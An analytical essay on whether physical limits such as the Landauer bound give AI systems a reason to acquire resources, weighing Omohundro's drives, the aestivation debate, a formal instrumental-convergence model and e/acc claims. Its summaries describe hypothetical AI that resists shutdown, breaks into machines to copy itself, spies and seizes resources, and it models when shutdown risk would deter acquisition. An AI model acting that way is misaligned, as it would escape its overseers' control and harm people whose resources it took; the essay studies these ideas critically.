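The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) gave the best-known argument that AI systems will gather resources whatever their goals. His example in *The Basic AI Drives* is a robot built to play chess. Unless its designers take special care, he argues, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He calls such tendencies drives, meaning they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

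Steve Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) lists the resources as "space, time, free energy and matter" and argues that having more of them helps with almost any goal. A later version of the argument, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), gives the example of a chess robot that needs computing power to run its algorithms and with more money could buy chess books and hire tutors.

Omohundro's list includes free energy because a system with more of it can do more, and money could be included for the same reason. This would be true even if physics set no minimum cost for steering, so the minimum costs matter to his conclusion only if they give a system a separate reason to acquire resources.

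### From a narrow target to a need for energy

An argument from physical cost would need five steps:

1. A narrower target requires the system to remove more entropy.
2. Removing entropy takes free energy or information.
3. The system needs more of these than it has.
4. Acquiring more is the cheapest way to make up the difference.
5. The system acts on this.

If every step held, a system with an exacting goal would have a reason to acquire resources because the goal was exacting.

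A more exacting goal often doesn't require removing more entropy. Some targets are states the system would reach anyway, like the marble at the bottom of the bowl. In other cases, the goal is exacting because few of the possible actions would achieve it. Suppose an AI system has to write a program of 10,000 characters, at 8 bits each, over random memory cells. This takes at least 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules. If only one in a trillion programs would do the job, rather than half of them, a suitable program is harder to find, but writing it takes the same minimum energy because the memory still ends up holding one exact string.

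The most secure step in the argument is that steering requires free energy or information, which follows from the second law. But the amounts required are usually far too small for the system to run short. At the Landauer limit, the 4,800 joules that *ProgRouter* budgets for a single task could overwrite about 200 billion terabytes of random data.

The exceptions are goals that involve large amounts of matter. Freezing a million tonnes of lake water when the surroundings are at 300 K takes at least 3.3 × 10¹³ joules of work, or about ten hours of Colossus 2's power. A system with that goal might well need more energy than it had. The energy needed depends on the amount of water, and adding a particular pattern on the surface of the ice to the goal would increase it by almost nothing.

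When a system does run short of resources, it can economize instead of acquiring more. Omohundro (2007) also describes a drive towards efficiency, which leads to reversible computation and to physical actions that waste almost no energy. In his 2013 version, he notes that a system spends resources on an efficiency improvement once and benefits from it for the rest of its life. Today's chips use at least hundreds of millions of times the Landauer limit per operation, so there is a lot of room for improvement.

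Using resources more efficiently can still be harder than acquiring more of them. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the futurist Anders Sandberg said that most of what our civilization does could run far more efficiently, but that reforming services to work better seems very complicated. An AI system that needs another kilowatt-hour today could much more easily buy one for 10 cents than invent a reversible processor. Buying is cheaper in this case because of the state of technology and the price of electricity.

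Whether a shortage leads a system to acquire resources depends on the system's abilities, goals and rules, not on physics. A system acts on a shortage only if it detects it, can plan around it, and has no goal or rule against doing so. It could also ask its operators for more power or report that it can't finish the task. A system whose goal was to use as few resources as possible would have a reason not to acquire more.

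### Finished, lasting and open-ended goals

How much energy a goal can use depends more on whether it is ever finished than on how narrow it is. The table compares three goals at 300 K. The archive holds 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes, and each bit flips by itself once every ten years on average. The system has to keep all but one in a million bits correct.

| Goal | Minimum energy | Effect of doubling an adequate supply |
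|---|---|---|
| Hit one target that is 1,000 times narrower | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J more, once | None |
| Maintain the archive | 1.8 × 10⁻¹³ W, without end | Stored fuel lasts twice as long |
| Erase as many bits as possible | No upper limit | Twice as many erasures |

Hitting a single narrower target takes negligible extra energy, even when repeated many times. A system that hit a billion such targets every second for a century would need less than a tenth of a joule more than if the targets had been 1,000 times wider. The extra energy grows if the system has to place many particles separately. Making the target 1,000 times narrower for each of 6 × 10²³ independent particles, the number of molecules in 18 grams of water, takes about 17,000 joules, or roughly a third of the energy in a phone battery.

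The archive needs a steady supply of energy because flips keep adding entropy for the controller to remove. The required power doubles if the archive doubles in size or if the permitted error falls from one in a million to one in a trillion. Since the goal has no end date, any fixed stock of energy will eventually run out. But a billion years of maintenance takes a minimum of only about 5,700 joules, not much more than the budget for that single *ProgRouter* task.

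Holding matter in place by feedback can take much more. Keeping a one-micrometre bead in water to within a nanometre in all three directions takes at least 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts. For 10¹⁸ beads, with a total volume of half a cubic metre, the minimum is about 6 kilowatts for as long as the goal lasts. A system that used only this method would have a reason to secure a power supply, but it would need no power to hold the beads if it glued them in place instead.

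Every additional joule is useful to the system only if its goal is open-ended, such as erasing as many bits as possible. With energy E available at temperature T, it can erase at most E/(kT ln 2) bits, so each additional joule raises that maximum by the same amount. If the goal were to erase a trillion bits, 3 × 10⁻⁹ joules would be enough at room temperature.

Halving the energy used per computation halves the energy needed by a system with a finished or bounded goal. If the goal is instead to do as much computation as possible, the same improvement doubles the computation the system gets from each additional joule, so it has more to gain from acquiring energy.

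### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, considered the extreme of the open-ended case. To explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations in such a large and old universe, they proposed that the oldest civilizations may be aestivating, which means sleeping through a hot season.

One argument is based on the assumption that nearly all goals benefit from more resources, and uses computation as a measure of what a civilization can achieve. An advanced civilization could make most of its computation reversible, but it would still have to erase bits to correct errors and create blank memory. Erasing a bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, so a joule can erase more bits at a lower temperature.

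The coldest large heat sink available to a civilization, at least in the long run, is the background radiation that fills space. It is now at about 3 K and cools exponentially as the universe expands. After about 1.4 trillion years it reaches a floor of around 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K, set by radiation associated with the expansion. A civilization that saved its energy until then could do about 10³⁰ times as much irreversible computation with it as it could today. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the mass-energy of the Earth would then power more computation than burning the entire observable universe would today.

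The full multiplier would be very hard to use. Near the final temperature, a civilization the size of a galaxy supercluster would need 100 quadrillion years to radiate away the heat from a single erasure. Sandberg and colleagues describe a more realistic system that runs at 10⁻⁸ K, the point below which quantum tunnelling causes more errors than heat does. Waiting to run at that temperature would still allow about 10⁹³ erasures, roughly 300 million times as many as the same energy would allow at 3 K.

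This argument favours waiting over expanding. By the paper's estimates, a civilization expanding at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 70,000 times the mass of one supercluster, which is a small gain compared with the factor of 10³⁰ from waiting. Sandberg and colleagues suggest in a footnote that civilizations with bounded goals might be content to wait at home, although they add that this would be risky if others were expanding. A civilization with an open-ended goal would gather what it could reach and then wait.

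Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, rejected the argument for waiting until the universe is colder. Any system out of equilibrium can absorb entropy, so the entropy need not go into the background radiation. Such a system can absorb an amount equal to its negentropy, the difference between its present entropy and the highest entropy it could have with the same energy. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of error at any background temperature.

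Suppose a civilization has two one-kilogram tanks of water, one at 300 K and the other at 360 K. An ideal heat engine running between them can power a device that erases memory and releases the heat into the cooler tank. No energy leaves, so the tanks finish at 330 K with their total energy unchanged. Their entropy has risen by

ΔS = C ln[330²/(300 × 360)] ≈ 35 J/K

where C is the heat capacity of one tank, about 4,190 joules per kelvin. Dividing by k ln 2 gives 3.6 × 10²⁴ erased bits. The temperature of space appears nowhere in the calculation, so the civilization would gain nothing by waiting for it to fall.

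According to Bennett and colleagues, the aestivation argument assumes that all of a civilization's stored energy is free energy, in a store that can supply a huge amount of work but cannot absorb entropy. The real universe is full of hot stars, cold planets and other things that can absorb entropy.

Waiting would pay off later, once everything the civilization controlled had reached a single temperature and only the contrast with the background remained. In their model, a body with constant heat capacity C at temperature T_R can then power at most

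N = (C/k ln 2) × [T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)]

erasures before it cools to the background temperature T. A body at 300 K yields about twice as many erasures against a background at 1.5 K as against one at 3 K. An impatient civilization that cools the body to 3 K right away gets almost nothing more as the background continues to cool. Each small temperature drop ΔT yields erasures in proportion to (ΔT)², while the number of such drops grows only as 1/ΔT, so the total vanishes as the steps get smaller.

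Even at that stage, the civilization could avoid waiting by building a large insulated container to trap some of the background radiation. It could then release entropy into the trapped radiation and recover the benefit later, because it would still control that radiation. It could repeat this as long as there was matter to build more containers.

This removes the case for waiting but gives a civilization more reason to acquire matter. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the universe is an "additional incentive" to take control of as much matter as possible, even matter that is inert and already at equilibrium. They add that the same reasoning applies to any project limited by friction, such as galaxy-scale art.

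The reply is more convincing than the original claim on thermodynamics, since its two-tank calculation uses only the second law. It is less certain on cosmology because its model leaves out the falling density of the background radiation. According to the reply, this could undermine both its own argument and the original claim.

Perfectly reversible computers would not remove the incentive either. Bennett and colleagues note that a computer driven forward at a finite speed produces entropy through friction, in inverse proportion to the time each operation takes. If errors also occur at a constant rate, the entropy per operation is

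s = a/t + bt

where t is the time per operation and a and b depend on the machine. The best pace is t = √(a/b), and the cost is then 2√(ab), which is above zero. A fixed stock of negentropy therefore supports only a fixed number of operations, and a civilization that wants more operations needs more negentropy.

An AI system may also have a reason to acquire resources early. Sandberg and colleagues find that a civilization can reach more galaxies if it sets out earlier, because the expansion of the universe is carrying most galaxies out of reach. The burning of stars in the meantime matters less, because a typical star loses less than 0.1% of its mass as light over its lifetime. That loss is minor for a civilization that can convert any mass into energy, but serious for one that depends on fusion.

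Both papers give a patient civilization a reason to acquire resources if its goal has no upper limit. They give no such reason to a system with a goal it can finish, and their arguments don't depend on how narrow the goal is.

### Resources that are free for the taking

Someone defending the argument from physical cost could accept all these figures and still point out that 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules is greater than zero. If taking energy has no downside, even the smallest benefit is a reason to take it.

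*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) develops a mathematical model of this reply. The model's universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. Its resources determine which actions are available, and an action can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states. It is indifferent to a region if it assigns the same value to every state of that region.

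In this model, extra resources never harm the agent because they only add possible actions. A *cheap lunch* is a plan that borrows resources, returns all of them and produces more. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. A *free lunch* produces resources without borrowing any. If the agent's current plan produces nothing in a region the agent is indifferent to, the agent can add a cheap lunch there without lowering its utility, provided the cheap lunch needs only resources the plan leaves idle.

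Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that such agents will tend to seize all available resources. The agents will trade with others only while trade brings in more than force would. They will spare the places where people live only if their utility function values the state of those places, and perhaps not even then.

But the result about cheap lunches shows only that taking the resources is no worse than leaving them. Taking them is better only if the agent's best possible plan includes an action that it could not perform without them. An agent that has a full battery and needs to spend only another 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules has no such action, so taking the resources and leaving them are equally good for it, and the model doesn't predict which it will do.

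If an agent is otherwise indifferent between acquiring resources and leaving them, any acquisition cost that it doesn't recover is a reason to leave them. A coding agent uses an estimated 340 joules per request, so just writing a message to ask for more power would take about 10²² times the energy that the narrower target requires.

The model also leaves out risk. Every action has a known result, and no one switches the agent off for taking things. Suppose an agent has a chance p of succeeding with what it has and a chance p + Δ with extra resources, but the attempt to get them carries a risk r that someone shuts it down first. Acquisition raises its overall chance only if

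r < Δ/(p + Δ)

If the resources would raise the chance of success from 99% to 99.1%, the agent should not acquire them unless the risk is below about one in a thousand.

An agent with an open-ended goal should accept far larger risks. If what it achieves is proportional to its resources, and it cares only about the average result, doubling those resources is worth any risk of total failure below 50%. An agent powerful enough to act without being stopped faces hardly any risk. The reply is therefore strongest for very capable agents with open-ended goals, which would have the same incentive even if the Landauer limit were a thousand times lower.

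### Search, access and spare capacity

Most of an agent's practical reasons to acquire resources come from difficulties that the physical minimum leaves out.

The energy needed for trial-and-error search grows exponentially with the number of bits of selection. If an agent needs about a million attempts at 4,800 joules each, its electricity costs about $130 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A target 1,000 times narrower raises this to about $130,000, even though the physical minimum rises by only 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. The agent then has a strong reason to look for more computing power, and just as strong a reason to look for a better search method. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) counts time among the physical resources of computation, alongside energy, entropy and free energy. An agent with a deadline may need more machines even if it has all the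 energy it can use.

Information can be worth far more than the energy needed to store it. Recording a 50-bit password takes at least 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, but the password may give access to a channel that would otherwise stay closed. Omohundro expects AI systems to seek information by trading, spying, breaking into computers and building better sensors. He also describes a first-mover advantage, because a system that takes a resource early can use it for longer and keep others from using it. This advantage gives a system a reason to acquire resources only if it has rivals.

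Spare capacity protects against failures that an agent can't predict. Omohundro expects systems to store their data redundantly, spread it over different locations and make copies of themselves. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists extra hardware, backups and protection among the uses of matter and free energy. An agent maintaining the 125-terabyte archive needs almost no power to correct random bit flips, but it might want a second building in case the first burns down. This demand for spare capacity is the most plausible way for a bounded goal to lead to open-ended acquisition, because a system that tries to make success as certain as possible can always find another risk to guard against.

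The online essay *Cognitive Work and AI Safety* tries to connect such advantages to thermodynamics. It defines cognitive work as directed changes in the world's information that are unlikely to occur by chance, and compares a data centre running AI models to a power plant. A commenter argues that training a model lowers entropy and so requires a minimum amount of work, and that posing an existential threat may also require a minimum amount of cognitive work.

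Training does have a minimum energy, but it is tiny. Setting 410 million 16-bit parameters to exact values removes at most 6.6 billion bits of entropy. This takes about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules at the Landauer limit, but Takahashi and Hayashi estimate that training a model of that size took 2.9 × 10⁹ joules. Another commenter objects, correctly, that algorithms can be copied and that passwords can unlock optimization. Copying trained parameters has the same minimum as setting them, however much work went into finding them. We therefore can't use cognitive work in this sense to estimate how much energy an AI system needs to become dangerous, or how much it would seek.

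### Whether thermodynamics favours energy-hungry systems

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that wants technology, including AI, to advance as fast as possible. Some supporters claim that physics favours systems that use more energy. If so, AI systems might tend to use a lot of energy whatever their goals. The movement's statement *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* claims that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. It cites the physicist Jeremy England, whose work on the subject includes *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012).

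The exponential comes from a well-established result. For a system in contact with surroundings at temperature T, compare the probability of a path between two states with the probability of the same path run backwards. If the forward path releases heat Q,

P(forward)/P(backward) = e^(Q/kT)

The molecular clock that steps along a track follows the same rule, so a path that releases 10 kT is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse.

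England applied this to driven systems, which receive energy from an outside source such as light or an oscillating field. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) explains that the drive raises and lowers the energy of the system's current arrangement. When that energy is high, the barrier to leaving is lower, so the system can hop to another arrangement. If it then releases the absorbed energy as heat, it is unlikely to hop back. Over time, the system may come to look well adapted to the drive. England calls this dissipative adaptation.

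The equation compares a path only with its own reverse. Suppose a system in state A can move to state B, releasing 10 kT of heat, or to state C, releasing 1 kT. If the barrier to C is much lower, the system may move to C a thousand times as often, even though that path releases less heat. Over longer times, the outcome depends on every route into and out of each state. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* makes this point and describes dissipative adaptation as still somewhat controversial.

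*Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), from England's group, makes a narrower claim than the e/acc statement does. It argues that driven systems should tend to pass through organized states that are exceptionally reliable at absorbing and dissipating energy from their particular drive. This tendency doesn't mean that a system will seek out new sources of energy.

The same mechanism can also have the opposite effect, with the system absorbing less energy than before, because it readily leaves arrangements that the drive shakes strongly and stays longer in those the drive barely affects. *Emergence of energy-avoiding and energy-seeking behaviours in nonequilibrium dissipative quantum systems* (2022) reports both kinds of behaviour.

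Turning free energy into entropy doesn't require life or intelligence. The Moon has neither, yet it absorbs almost 90% of the sunlight that reaches it and turns it into heat, while the Earth absorbs about 70%.

A better argument for the e/acc prediction would rely on competition. If AI systems that gather more energy can make more copies of themselves, they may become more common. This would be natural selection, which works only if the systems copy themselves, compete for energy, and pass on their habits. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* stresses that its argument does not refer to self-replication or natural selection, so it can't support the argument from competition.

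The e/acc statement also concludes that people should follow the "will of the universe" by helping civilization capture more free energy. In a comment on the statement, a reader imagines a doctor who declines to treat a patient's cancer because the universe wants the nutrients in her body to return to the soil. Even if physics made systems that use a lot of energy more likely, that would not be a reason to build them.
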